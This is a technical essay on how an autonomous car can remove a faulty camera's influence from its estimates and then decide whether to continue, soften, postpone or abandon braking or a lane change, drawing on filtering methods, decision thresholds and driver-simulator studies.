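In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that records the grounds for each conclusion another program draws. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that each conclusion in Doyle's system has one or more justifications, which list the other conclusions it depends on. The system marks a conclusion "in" if at least one justification is valid and "out" if none is. When a premise goes "out", the system uses these records to find every conclusion that has lost its last valid justification and marks it "out" too.

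Doyle's system also forbids circular support. That rule matters in a car, where a tracker may accept a doubtful detection because an existing track predicted an object there. If the track came from the same camera, the track and the detection support each other, and the car should discard both if it rejects the camera's evidence.

De Kleer's version labels each conclusion with the sets of basic assumptions that are enough to support it. Suppose a car relies on three assumptions: the camera works (C), the radar works (R) and the wheel-speed sensors work (W).

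| Conclusion | Sets that support it | After withdrawing C |
|---|---|---|
| The car is travelling at 20 m/s | {W} | Stands |
| A vehicle is in the next lane | {C}, {R} | Stands, on the radar alone |
| An object is 60 m ahead | {C} | Withdrawn |
| The car must brake hard now | {C, W} | Withdrawn |

Withdrawing C removes every set that contains it. The belief that there is a vehicle in the next lane remains because the radar is enough to support it, but the belief that the car needs to brake hard is removed because it depends on both the distance and the speed.

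With these labels, a program can look up what would follow without the camera before anyone decides that the camera is faulty, so a supervisor could have that answer ready when the alarm comes. The system also records combinations of assumptions that lead to a contradiction, which de Kleer calls *nogoods*. If the radar should have detected the object but did not, {C, R} becomes a nogood, meaning that at least one of the two sensors is wrong. The system can still work out the consequences of trusting each sensor separately.

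The drawback is how quickly the number of combinations grows. With *n* assumptions there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so ten sensors with one assumption each give up to 1,024. To distrust the camera only from a certain moment on, the system would need separate assumptions for separate stretches of time. If every frame had its own assumption, one second of video at ten frames a second would multiply the possible combinations by another 1,024. De Kleer's system avoids listing most of them, but a car would still have to group its readings into larger blocks.

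Dependency records can also make a conclusion look better supported than it is. The repair method that Wang and colleagues built for language-model agents keeps a step if one trusted source supports it, even if only in part. Similarly, the radar might detect something in the next lane without showing that it is a lorry.

Some dependencies may be missing from the record. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites as a precedent a database algorithm called Delete and Rederive, which first deletes everything that might depend on the withdrawn item and then restores whatever the remaining evidence supports. In a car, a real pedestrian could vanish from the estimate between the two steps, so the software should finish both before it passes the result to the planner.

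Experiments by Wang and colleagues give some idea of how much a narrow repair can miss. In 150 test cases, their selective method corrected 85.3% of the failed answers, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. The selective method also needed 41.8% fewer calls to the model. But when the agents used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred at a rate of 26.6%, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. These figures do not transfer to cars, though a car faces the same choice between a quick, narrow repair and a slower, more thorough one.

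### Subtracting a measurement

Most of what a car estimates is numerical, and several sensors usually contribute to each number. The standard tool for combining them is the *Kalman filter*, which repeatedly predicts a quantity and then corrects the prediction with new measurements. It weights each source by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a version called the *information form*, in which independent measurements simply add up. For a single distance, the filter keeps two running totals:

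*Y* = Σ 1/σᵢ²  and  *y* = Σ *z*ᵢ/σᵢ²

Here *z*ᵢ is the distance according to source *i*, and σᵢ² is its variance. The combined estimate is *y*/*Y*, with a variance of 1/*Y*.

Suppose the car already expected an object ahead, with a rough distance estimate of 90 m. The camera then measures the distance as 60 m and the radar measures it as 88 m.

| Source | Distance (m) | Variance (m²) | Precision | Distance × precision |
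|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior estimate | 90 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| Camera | 60 | 4 | 0.250 | 15.00 |
| Radar | 88 | 9 | 0.111 | 9.78 |
| All three combined | 69.2 | 2.69 | 0.371 | 25.68 |
| Combined without the camera | 88.2 | 8.26 | 0.121 | 10.68 |

With all three sources, the estimated distance to the object is 69.2 m, with a standard deviation of 1.6 m. Subtracting the camera's entries from the two totals raises the estimate to 88.2 m and the standard deviation to 2.9 m, exactly the result the other two sources give on their own.

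The first estimate's lower uncertainty was misleading. Its standard deviation was smaller than either sensor's, even though the two readings were 28 m apart. The formula calculates the variance only from the sensors' stated accuracies, so disagreement between the readings does not increase it.

Subtraction works here because the three sources are independent and nothing has happened since the filter combined them. If the radar's distance had come from a tracker that also used camera images, some of the camera's error would remain after the subtraction.

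Time causes a further problem because the filter adds variance between measurements to allow for unpredictable movement. Suppose it adds 4 m² to the combined variance of 2.69 m², giving a total of 6.69 m² and a precision of 0.149. Subtracting the camera's original 0.25 would then give a precision of about −0.10, which is meaningless. The correct variance without the camera is 8.26 + 4 = 12.26 m². The added variance has already reduced the camera's contribution to the precision, so subtracting the full 0.25 removes too much.

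Many filters are also nonlinear. A radar measures distance and direction, for example, while the tracker may store positions on a flat grid. The filter converts between the two by approximating a curve with a straight line at the current estimate. If a bad camera reading has shifted that estimate, the filter puts the line in the wrong place for every later measurement, and subtracting the camera's entry does not correct those approximations.

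*Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) describes a "back out" step that withdraws an update if the estimate looks better without it. This is easy because the filter still has the estimate from before the update. If a car detects a fault half a second after an update, it can withdraw that update the same way only if it has saved the earlier estimate.

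Finally, a bad reading can change which other readings the filter accepts. Suppose the filter rejects any measurement with a squared, scaled residual above 10.83, the threshold given earlier for a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If the camera's faulty reading of 60 m arrives first, its score against the prior is 30²/104, or about 8.7, so the filter accepts it. The estimate moves to 61.2 m with a variance of 3.8. The radar's reading of 88 m then scores about 56, so the filter rejects it, even though the radar is working and its reading would have passed easily without the camera's. Subtracting the camera reading afterwards only restores the vague prior of 90 m, give or take 10 m, because the radar reading was never included.

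Tracking engineers can remove an old measurement without repeating all the calculations that followed it. In *Removal of Out-of-Sequence Measurements from Tracks*, Bar-Shalom and Chen (2009) presented an approximate method that does this in one step. They designed it for measurements assigned to the wrong object, but removing a faulty sensor's measurements is a similar task. In a 2011 dissertation, *GMTI radar track segment association and out-of-sequence measurement processing*, Shuo Zhang developed an optimal method that needs only the stored estimates and their covariances. Its advantage over the one-step method is greatest when the unwanted measurement is almost an outlier, as a faulty camera's often is. Neither method restores the radar reading that the filter rejected.

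### Rollback and replay

The most thorough repair is to return to an estimate from before the fault and rerun the filter from there without the camera data. Robots already use a similar method for data that arrive late. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a filter that runs 200 times a second and sometimes receives satellite positions 300 milliseconds late. It keeps one second of history, inserts the late position at the time it refers to, and reapplies all the later measurements.

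To remove a camera's influence, the software would load the last estimate from before the fault and replay all the later sensor readings except the camera's. In the example above, the radar's 88 m reading would go through the rejection test again and pass. The replay would also redo the linear approximations and the decisions about which detection belongs to which object, without the camera's influence.

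The replay has to cover every estimate that exchanged information with the faulty one. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) examines a network of filters that share measurements. When a measurement arrives late, the filters must reprocess all the intermediate measurements in an appropriate order, because redoing only some leaves the filters with inconsistent records of how their errors are related. If a car's position filter and its object trackers share camera data, they should roll back together.

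One second of history at this rate means only about 200 filter steps, which is little work for a single object. Having the data is harder. According to Zhang's dissertation, most real tracking systems do not store past measurements. *UltimateKalman* (2022), a filtering program, can re-estimate past states, but not those of old steps the user has told it to "forget" to save memory. A car could save space by storing the objects found in each image instead of the images themselves, but it could not then run a different detector on the old frames.

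A replay corrects the estimate but doesn't change the physical situation. In the braking example, the car has already slowed to 17 m/s, and the driver behind may already be braking. The replay must therefore keep the car's recorded movements, including the braking that the bad reading caused.

### Lower weights and fault exclusion

Another way to organise the estimate is as a *factor graph*, a network that links the unknown quantities to the measurements that bear on them. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, each measurement adds one term to a sum of squared errors, and the software looks for the values that minimise the sum. To remove a camera reading, it can set the weight of that term to zero and solve again. It also recalculates its linear approximations each time it solves, which avoids relying on approximations made around the wrong values. But once it has condensed old measurements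 into a summary to save space, it can no longer remove one of them.

Factor graphs can also reduce the weight of readings that fit badly, without any alarm from a monitor. One common method, the *Huber loss*, makes the penalty for large errors grow in proportion to the error instead of its square. This works well if most readings are good, but with only two sensors it can favour the wrong one. In the distance example, applying a standard Huber loss to both sensors moves the estimate from 69.2 m to about 67.6 m, closer to the faulty camera, because the camera has the smaller stated variance. Unlike the Huber loss, the monitor provides a reason to doubt the camera that does not depend on how well its readings fit.

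If the monitor's result is inconclusive, the car can increase the camera's variance instead of removing the camera's reading. In the example, raising the variance from 4 to 100 gives an estimate of 86.0 m. Gammelli and colleagues describe a car that does this in a rainstorm, relying more on radar until the camera's readings return to normal.

Extra variance represents random noise, so a constant error needs a different treatment. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) describes two ways to recover from a sensor fault. The spacecraft can leave the sensor out of further updates, or estimate the sensor's bias and correct for it. Leaving the sensor out does not correct its earlier readings. If a car could establish that a knock had turned its camera by half a degree, and when this happened, it could correct the stored readings and keep them.

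Satellite navigation has a well-developed procedure for deciding which measurement to exclude, called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM). A receiver needs at least four satellites because it has four unknowns: three coordinates and its clock error. A fifth satellite lets it check whether the measurements agree, and with a sixth it can leave out one satellite at a time and look for a set that does agree. For a single distance, the equivalent is a majority vote among three sensors, which works if only one has failed.

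*Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) adapts this idea to a drone's camera. The drone estimates its position from many visual features and uses a statistical test to check whether they are consistent with one another. If they aren't, it rejects outliers before calculating a limit on its likely position error. The test can catch a few mismatched features, but it can miss an error that shifts all of them together, as a knock to the camera might.

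### How far back to go

All these methods need the time the fault began, but the monitor usually detects the fault late. *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation* (2016) describes a scheme for aircraft sensors that declares a fault only after a sensor has exceeded a threshold a set number of times within a recent window. If a car's monitor ran ten tests a second and required five failed tests, the alarm would come at least 0.4 seconds after the first failed test. The monitor should therefore report the time of the first failed test along with the alarm. The aircraft scheme also gives less weight to sensors with large recent residuals, which limits the effect of a faulty sensor before the scheme confirms the fault.

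A car could start the removal at several points:

| Remove readings since | What may go wrong | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm | All the bad readings from the detection delay remain | Almost nothing |
| The first failed test | The early part of a slow fault remains | A short replay |
| The last check the camera passed | Good readings go too, and the check may have been unable to detect this fault | A longer replay and more storage |
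| The start of the stored history | Most of the removed readings may be good | The longest replay and the greatest loss of evidence |

Removing too little is often the more serious mistake. In the distance example, leaving in one bad camera reading shifts the estimate by 19 m. If the camera had correctly reported 88 m, removing its reading would only have raised the standard deviation from 1.6 m to 2.9 m. The car should therefore remove readings from before its best guess of when the fault began, provided another sensor covers the same area. If no other sensor does, as with the rear camera in the lane-change case, removing good readings can leave the car with no evidence about that lane.

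Even a fault that began ten minutes ago rarely requires ten minutes of replay, because the influence of old readings fades. A tracker that moves its estimate a fifth of the way toward each new reading keeps 80% of the previous estimate. After 20 readings, or two seconds at ten frames a second, a reading retains about 1% of its original effect. This helps only if good readings have come in since. If the camera has been faulty for ten minutes and nothing else has observed the object, the whole track is suspect. Some results do not fade, such as an obstacle saved to a map or a calibration setting learned from bad images. The car needs to mark these with their source so it can find them later.

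### Unknown space

When the car discards the camera's evidence, it should mark the space the camera covered as "unknown", not "empty". This follows from the earlier point about undercutting evidence, and de Kleer makes the same distinction between lacking a belief and believing its negation.

Many robots divide their surroundings into small cells and store the odds that each one is occupied. Suppose a cell starts at even odds, which usually means that no sensor has observed it. If three independent camera images each indicate that the cell is clear and divide the odds by four, the odds fall to 1 to 64, or about a 1.5% chance that the cell is occupied. Removing the three images returns the cell to even odds. Software that marks the cell as free when it deletes a camera object wrongly treats a lack of evidence as evidence that the cell is clear.

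In the braking case, the camera supplied evidence that an object was 60 m away and that the road up to it was clear. A fault across the whole lens undermines both. Discarding the camera's evidence therefore removes the reason for braking hard, but it may also change the nearest 60 m of road from clear to unknown, unless the radar or another sensor covers it.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, express the effect on the planner in terms of sets. Blocking the car's view does not change how the car moves, but it reduces the set of states that count as safe, because a road user may be hidden in the blocked area:

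*X*_safe,blocked ⊂ *X*_safe,clear

They mean a view blocked by something outside the car, such as a parked van, but a dirty lens leaves the same kind of gap. The real chance of an object being in any one unobserved spot is usually far below even odds, and was one in ten thousand in the earlier example. But at that rate, a car that drove through ten thousand such spots without checking them would hit something about once on average.

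### End-to-end learned driving

These repairs assume that the software keeps separate tracks, measurements or assumptions. In an *end-to-end* system, a neural network turns sensor data into a driving command or a planned path. The camera data affects millions of internal values, and the system keeps no record of which part of the output depends on it.

An engineer can still control what goes into the network. *Masking* replaces the camera's data with a blank or a signal that means "missing". It also provides a rough test of whether a decision depended on the camera. If the network commands the car to brake without the mask but not with it, the command probably depended on the camera. But the network may respond unpredictably to the mask itself unless it has been trained with missing camera data.

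*MambaFusion* (2026) presents an object detector trained to cope with missing sensors by randomly removing sensor inputs with a probability of 0.15. The detector kept 85.2% of its normal mean average precision without any cameras and 67.3% without lidar. These scores do not establish the paper's conclusion that the system preserves "essential safety margins", because they are averages over many objects and do not show whether the detector still finds the one directly ahead.

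The order of training can also matter. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) first trains a detector to work from cameras alone, then to combine them with lidar. The method improved detection in all five sensor-failure settings tested, and skipping the camera-only stage made detection much worse when lidar was unavailable. For a car with a faulty camera, the equivalent would be to start by training a version that works without cameras. The paper does not resolve how to handle cameras and lidar failing together, beyond the bad-weather conditions it tested.

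Discarding a camera's entire image wastes usable evidence if mud covers only a corner of the lens. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) trains a driving network with simulated damage and a map that grades each pixel from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). The damage includes eight kinds of camera failure, some of which affect only part of the picture, so the network can learn to discount the muddy corner and keep using the rest. According to the paper, the simulated faults do not fully model real ones.

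Simple on-off flags offer less protection. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a racing car that flags each of several sensor signals as 1 if it is valid and up to date, or 0 if it has dropped out or timed out. Losing the inertial sensor, the wheel-speed signal or every source of absolute position triggers an emergency stop, while losing an additional speed sensor leads to degraded operation. A similar timeout flag on a camera would miss a muddy lens, just as a checksum does.

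Masking new images also leaves the old ones in place if the network has a memory or takes several past frames as input. The car could clear the memory, which would discard good evidence too, or replay stored inputs with the camera masked from the start of the fault. If each pass through the network took 50 milliseconds, replaying two seconds of input at ten frames a second would take one second, during which a car travelling at 17 m/s would cover 17 m. A faster option is to run a second copy of the network all the time with the camera masked, so that an estimate made without the camera is ready when the alarm comes. Each sensor covered this way adds about as much computing as the original network needs, unless the copies can share some of their work.

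## Deciding whether to continue, soften or abandon the action

Once the car has removed the camera's evidence, it has a new estimate of the road but is still braking at 6 m/s². The supervisor has to choose among five responses.

| Response | Braking case | Lane-change case |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Keep braking at 6 m/s² | Complete the move |
| Soften | Ease off to 3 m/s² | Move across more slowly |
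| Postpone | Release the brakes, ready to reapply them | Wait just short of the lane line |
| Reverse | Release the brakes and return to 20 m/s | Steer back into the old lane |
| Fall back | Let a separate system stop the car | Let a separate system settle the car in one lane |

The last of these is quick only if the car has already prepared the plan. The choice among the others depends on how likely the obstacle still is to be real, how much harm each mistake would do and how much time is left.

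### When to release the brakes

Suppose that releasing the brakes before a real obstacle costs *H* and braking hard for nothing costs *R*. The two correct choices, braking for a real obstacle and releasing on a clear road, cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that the obstacle is there, releasing costs *pH* on average and braking costs (1 − *p*)*R*. Releasing is the better choice when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to

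*p* < *R*/(*R* + *H*)

If hitting the obstacle is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, then *H* = 100, *R* = 1 and the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

The monitor estimates the probability *q* that the camera is faulty, which is a different quantity. To get from one to the other, the supervisor needs to know how likely the obstacle is in each case:

*p* = (1 − *q*) × *p*_sound + *q* × *p*_faulty

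Suppose an obstacle is 50% likely if the camera is sound, since even a working camera raises false alarms, and 0.02% likely if it is faulty. If the monitor estimates a 90% probability of a fault, *p* is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.0002, or about 5%. That is five times the threshold, so fully releasing the brakes would be wrong even though the camera is probably faulty. The fault probability would have to be about 98% to bring *p* below the threshold. The monitor's estimate must already account for how rare faults are, as in the earlier base-rate calculation.

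These costs are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Harm of hitting the obstacle, relative to braking for nothing (*H*/*R*) | Release if the obstacle's probability is below | Certainty of the fault this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 82% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Impossible |

In the last row, the probability of an obstacle is still 0.02%, twice the threshold, even if the camera is definitely faulty. A supervisor using that threshold would therefore need evidence that the road is clear, as well as evidence of the fault, before it could release the brakes.

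The potential harms also change from moment to moment. If nobody is following, braking unnecessarily causes little more than discomfort, and the car belongs near the bottom of the table. A motorcycle close behind moves it towards the top. The formula also leaves out the danger from a following driver when the obstacle is real. If braking causes harm *R* whether or not the obstacle is real, the threshold becomes *R*/*H*, which is almost the same as long as *R* is much smaller than *H*.

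A working radar can justify releasing the brakes when evidence of a camera fault alone cannot. Suppose the monitor is 90% sure that the camera is faulty, so the probability of an obstacle is 5%, and the radar finds nothing. If the radar detects 95% of such objects, the probability falls to about 0.3%, well below the 1% threshold. If it detects only half of them, the probability falls only to 2.6%, and the brakes should stay on.

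### How long the car can wait

The threshold is calculated as if releasing the brakes were final, but the car can reapply them. In the braking example, the car is travelling at 17 m/s, is 50.8 m from the reported object and needs 24.1 m to stop. It can therefore coast for 26.7 m, or about 1.6 seconds, before it must brake again. If brake pressure takes 0.2 seconds to build, the car has about 1.4 seconds to gather evidence, enough for 14 readings from a sensor that takes ten a second.

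However, the 60 m used in this calculation came from the suspect camera. If the object was really 45 m away when braking began, the car can coast for only 0.7 seconds, and the brake delay still has to be subtracted from that. If it was 33 m away, there is no time to coast at all. The supervisor should therefore measure from the nearest point where no other sensor has ruled out an obstacle. It should also use the grip available on the road ahead. If a wet patch limited braking to 4 m/s², the original 1.6 seconds would shrink to about 0.9.

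Gentle braking gives the car more time than coasting does. At 2 m/s², it could wait 2.8 seconds before braking hard again. At 3 m/s², it would never need to brake hard again, though it would stop only just short of the object.

The loss calculation can also include softening and postponing. Suppose that easing the braking to 3 m/s² has a loss of 0.2 if the road is clear and 2 if the object is real, since the margin is small and the distance uncertain. Suppose also that if the car postpones braking, another sensor has a 95% chance of detecting a real object in time. If the object is real, postponing then leaves a 5% chance of a collision, which gives an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5.

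| Response | Cost if the object is real | Cost if the road is clear | Average cost at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep braking hard | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Soften | 2 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Postpone | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Release for good | 100 | 0 | 5.00 |

Softening and postponing both have an average loss less than a third that of braking hard. But postponing depends on the other sensor finding the object in time. If the chance of that were only 80%, the average loss from postponing would rise to 1.00, slightly worse than continuing to brake hard. Softening does not depend on a later detection, so it is the better default when the supervisor has little information about its remaining sensors.

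While the car still has room to stop, a final release is never better than postponing the decision. The supervisor should therefore wait until the last moment when braking would still avoid the object, then apply the 1% threshold using everything the other sensors have found by then.

### The point of no return

After that last moment, the postponed braking can no longer prevent a collision, but it can still make one less severe. If the car starts braking 0.2 seconds too late, it is 3.4 m short of the distance it needs and hits the object at about 6 m/s. If it starts half a second too late, it hits at about 10 m/s, compared with 17 m/s without any braking. A supervisor that has missed the deadline should therefore still brake if it then finds the object.

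A car that has slowed unnecessarily can speed up again, but it cannot undo a collision with the vehicle behind. While it is unclear whether continuing or abandoning the action would be the mistake, the car should favor a response that can still be reversed, unless that response is much more dangerous in the meantime.

In the lane-change case, waiting is harder because the car can miss its last safe chance to return before it has determined whether it can safely continue. Returning is easy while its wheels are still inside the old lane, because other drivers have had little time to react and the car only has to straighten up.

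Once the car is across the line, returning can be as dangerous as continuing. A driver behind may have accelerated into the gap the car seemed to be leaving. If the faulty rear camera also covered that part of the old lane, the supervisor can't rely on it for either lane. It must then compare the chance and severity of a collision on each side, using the other sensors and traffic data from before the fault. Straddling the line gives other drivers a moment to react, but it blocks two lanes and can only be temporary. When the car is almost entirely in the new lane, completing the move is usually best, because anyone it was going to hit there would already be beside it, and turning back would expose it to traffic in the old lane again.

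A driving-simulator experiment gives some idea of how long a car takes to return to its lane. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023), an automated system carried drivers over the centre line on a bend while a vehicle approached in the other lane. All 31 drivers using the system crossed the line, and they took an average of 1.91 seconds and 40 m to get back. They spent about 0.8 seconds of this reacting and moving their hands to the wheel. An automated supervisor could save much of that time, but steering and the car's movement took the remaining 1.1 seconds. In 1.1 seconds, a motorcycle travelling 10 m/s faster than the car gains 11 m on it. The supervisor has to include this time when it calculates whether the car can still turn back.

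### Why a commitment should resist reconsideration

Philosophers and computer scientists who study planning have argued against simply doing whatever looks best at each moment, which a car might try to do by re-evaluating its options many times a second. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that thinking takes time, during which the world can change. A plan saves time by ruling out options that conflict with it, but only if the agent does not keep reconsidering it. Plans should therefore be "relatively resistant to reconsideration", but still open to it because an agent forms them with incomplete knowledge.

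Their design has a *compatibility filter*, which blocks options that conflict with the current plan, and a *filter override*, which lets some of those options through under certain conditions. The agent then compares them with the plan, which it may decide to keep. A sensor alarm should likewise prompt the car to reconsider braking, but whether to release the brakes is a separate decision that depends on the probabilities and consequences above.

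Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when it reconsiders and *bold* when it does not. These words can mislead in the braking case, where the "cautious" agent is the one more willing to consider releasing the brake. Either habit can be the better one, depending on the situation. In their example, a robot called Rosie sets out to replace the tube in a broken video display. If Rosie discovers that somebody has merely turned down the contrast, reconsidering saves an expensive part. If Rosie finds that the old tube could be repaired, the repair turns out to be only slightly better than replacement, and working this out takes more time than the improvement is worth.

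The conditions for an override need tuning. If they are too sensitive, the agent deliberates needlessly, and if they are not sensitive enough, it misses changes that matter. Bratman and colleagues argue that no design can eliminate both kinds of mistake, because reducing one increases the other. They suggest that an agent might adjust the sensitivity itself when it notices too many of either. This is risky for a car on the road, since the failures it most needs to learn from are rare and may be fatal. Its engineers can set the sensitivity from test data instead.

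In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested policies of this kind in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes while new holes keep appearing. A bold agent finished its current plan before considering another. A cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, and an intermediate agent did so after a fixed number of ticks. The bold agent did best when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time on deliberation, while the cautious agent did best when the world changed very rapidly.

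A road changes quickly, which seems to favour frequent reconsideration. But the number of ticks is a poor guide to when a car should think again. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, objects that such policies respond to the passage of time, when what matters is how the agent and its surroundings have changed. Cariani prefers an approach from another Tileworld study, by Pollack and Ringuette, in which the agent reconsiders only if a new hole is worth more than the current one by a set margin:

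value of the alternative − value of the current goal > *v*

In Tileworld, an agent can easily work out the value of an alternative because it can read off the value of each hole. Elsewhere, this can take as much effort as the full deliberation it is meant to avoid. Cariani therefore proposes that an agent reconsider when an alternative is good enough on a single measure that takes almost no effort to check. In a car, an equivalent would be a fall in the grade of any sensor on which the current action depends, which the car can look up immediately if it keeps dependency records. A fault in a sensor that played no part in the decision to brake would then not affect the braking.

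Limited thinking time is a weaker reason for a car to stick to its plan than for Rosie, because driving software already replans many times a second. Pollack and Ringuette accepted that a separate filter may be redundant where deliberation is very simple. The stronger reasons for a car are that brakes take time to respond and other drivers adjust to what the car appears to be doing, so each change of plan has a downside even if the calculation takes no time.

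When careful deliberation does take time, the car can weigh that time against the likely benefit. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, treat deliberation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the decision minus what is lost by taking the time. Their agent estimated this value as it ran, and it outperformed agents with fixed bold or cautious policies in Tileworld. However, it knew in advance how its world tended to change. The researchers acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption, and a car on an unfamiliar road would know less about how its surroundings tend to change.

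In the braking example, the danger added by waiting depends on what the car does while it deliberates. If it keeps braking hard, the danger from behind grows at once. If it coasts, waiting adds almost no danger for about 1.4 seconds, after which the danger rises sharply. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) includes such a deadline in a program that finds its way across a 9 × 9 grid. The program first gets a quick answer based on past experience. If there is reason to doubt that answer, it uses a slower method, but only if that method can finish in the time remaining and the expected gain is large enough to justify the time it takes.

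If a car needs 0.4 seconds to replan carefully and has 1.4 seconds left, the ratio of replanning time to time left is 0.29. With 0.3 seconds left, the ratio is 1.33, so the car would have to act on the quick answer. In the braking case, it should then brake unless the obstacle's probability has already fallen below the threshold.

### Preventing repeated changes of mind

A single threshold can make the car switch back and forth between braking and coasting. Suppose the estimated probability of an obstacle is 0.8% in one frame, 1.2% in the next and 0.9% in the one after. With a threshold of 1%, the car would release the brakes, apply them and release them again within 0.3 seconds. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car might never properly brake or coast, and the driver behind would see the brake lights flicker.

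The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using a different threshold for each direction of change. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The car might release the brakes only when the probability falls below 0.5% and reapply them only when it rises above 2%. In between, it would continue what it was already doing.

The stricter release threshold delays the decision. Suppose the probability of an obstacle is 5% and each further radar reading that finds nothing halves the odds. It takes three readings to get below 1% and four to get below 0.5%, so at ten readings a second, hysteresis adds a tenth of a second. The higher threshold for braking again also adds a delay, which is more dangerous because the car may be approaching a real object. Engineers can therefore set the upper threshold closer to 1% than the lower one. They can also remove it altogether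 as the car nears the point of no return, where the decision should rest on a simple comparison of the expected harm from braking and from not braking.

Another remedy is a *minimum hold time*, during which the car may not change its decision again. At 17 m/s, the car would travel about 5 m during a 0.3-second hold after releasing the brakes, which would use roughly a fifth of the available 1.4 seconds. The car should therefore be able to reapply the brakes at any time, even if it must wait before releasing them. A rule that delayed all changes equally would protect passengers from jolts but increase the risk of a collision, a risk that Uber took when it built a delay before emergency braking into its test cars.

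Delaying a release can also slow the car more than necessary. If the monitor takes 0.4 seconds to confirm a fault with repeated tests and hysteresis adds 0.1 seconds, the car brakes hard for an extra half-second and loses another 3 m/s. Softening the braking on the first alarm, before the monitor confirms the fault, prevents much of this loss. The supervisor can then reserve the stricter tests for a full release.

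People also seem to need extra evidence before they reverse a movement. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, describe an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which volunteers watched a cloud of moving dots and pushed a handle about 20 cm left or right to indicate the direction. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move. Some volunteers still changed direction on the way, more often from the wrong answer to the right one. The researchers proposed that the brain was still processing the last of what the eyes had seen when the movement started, and that the hand changed course only if this late evidence crossed a second "change-of-mind" bound.

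Driving software has a similar backlog. When the car starts to brake, the computer may still be processing radar readings taken a moment earlier, and these can be as relevant to the decision as new ones. A supervisor that used only readings taken after the alarm would ignore evidence it already had. The comparison is limited, however, because a volunteer who changed direction late risked only a wrong answer about the dots.

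### How people respond to over-cautious braking

The value of *R*, the harm from braking unnecessarily, depends largely on the people in and around the car. Engineers call unneeded automatic braking *phantom braking*. Berge, de Winter and colleagues explain it in *Phantom braking in automated vehicles* using signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal from noise. With imperfect sensors, a car that brakes on weaker evidence avoids more accidents ahead but also brakes unnecessarily more often, which risks collisions from behind. Reducing both missed hazards and phantom braking at the same time requires better evidence.

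Brussels Signal (2026) reports such a collision on the French A40 motorway in April 2025. The driver of a 2020 Peugeot 208 testified that the car braked fully at about 120 km/h for no visible reason, causing a rear-end collision. Drivers of various makes of car came forward with similar stories, and by the middle of the year there were more than 300 detailed accounts. These show that the problem worries drivers, but not how often it happens, because nobody counted the journeys without an incident. A driver's account also cannot establish whether a sensor was at fault.

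When the car brakes unnecessarily, few drivers manage to correct it. Paula and colleagues tested this in the same simulator with 32 drivers. The car was following its lane automatically when it mistook a turning vehicle for an obstacle in its path, sounded a warning and braked. The drivers could see a truck behind them in the mirror. They could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

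| What the driver did before the car stopped | Number of drivers |
|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator and cancelled the braking | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Did not move the right foot | 9 |

Half of the drivers had read an information sheet on how to override the system, but they did no better than the rest. The seven who overrode it took an average of 0.82 seconds to move their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal. In those 1.9 seconds, a car braking at 5 m/s², the minimum that UN rules require of emergency braking, loses about 34 km/h. Five of the seven hesitated, and in the most extreme case the driver's foot went back and forth between the pedals. Seven people are too few for a reliable average, but the wider result is clear enough that a design should not count on the driver to undo a false emergency stop.

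Drivers are understandably reluctant to press the accelerator after a collision warning, because it goes against what they have practised. That reluctance protects them when the warning is right. According to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System*, trials with drivers led designers to require them to press the accelerator, the brake and then the accelerator again before the car will drive on. A startled driver is unlikely to do this by accident. The sequence makes it harder to cancel a correct stop, but it also makes a mistaken stop last longer.

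False warnings do much less harm than false braking. In another simulator study, *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, more than two-thirds of drivers lifted their foot off the accelerator after a false warning, but only about 6% braked. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, considers an occasional needless warning acceptable as long as drivers still believe the system, but regards groundless hard braking as dangerous when other traffic is following. This supports a graded response to weak evidence, in which the car warns or slows gently before it brakes hard.

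Frequent false alarms can also make drivers less attentive. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive? (2020)* describes an experiment in which 48 people drove through a simulated suburb with automatic emergency braking. The system missed hazards for some drivers, raised false alarms for others, and worked perfectly for the rest. Drivers with less sensitive systems stayed more vigilant and coped better when the braking later failed in a potentially fatal situation. Drivers did worse as the level of automation rose, whichever way the system erred.

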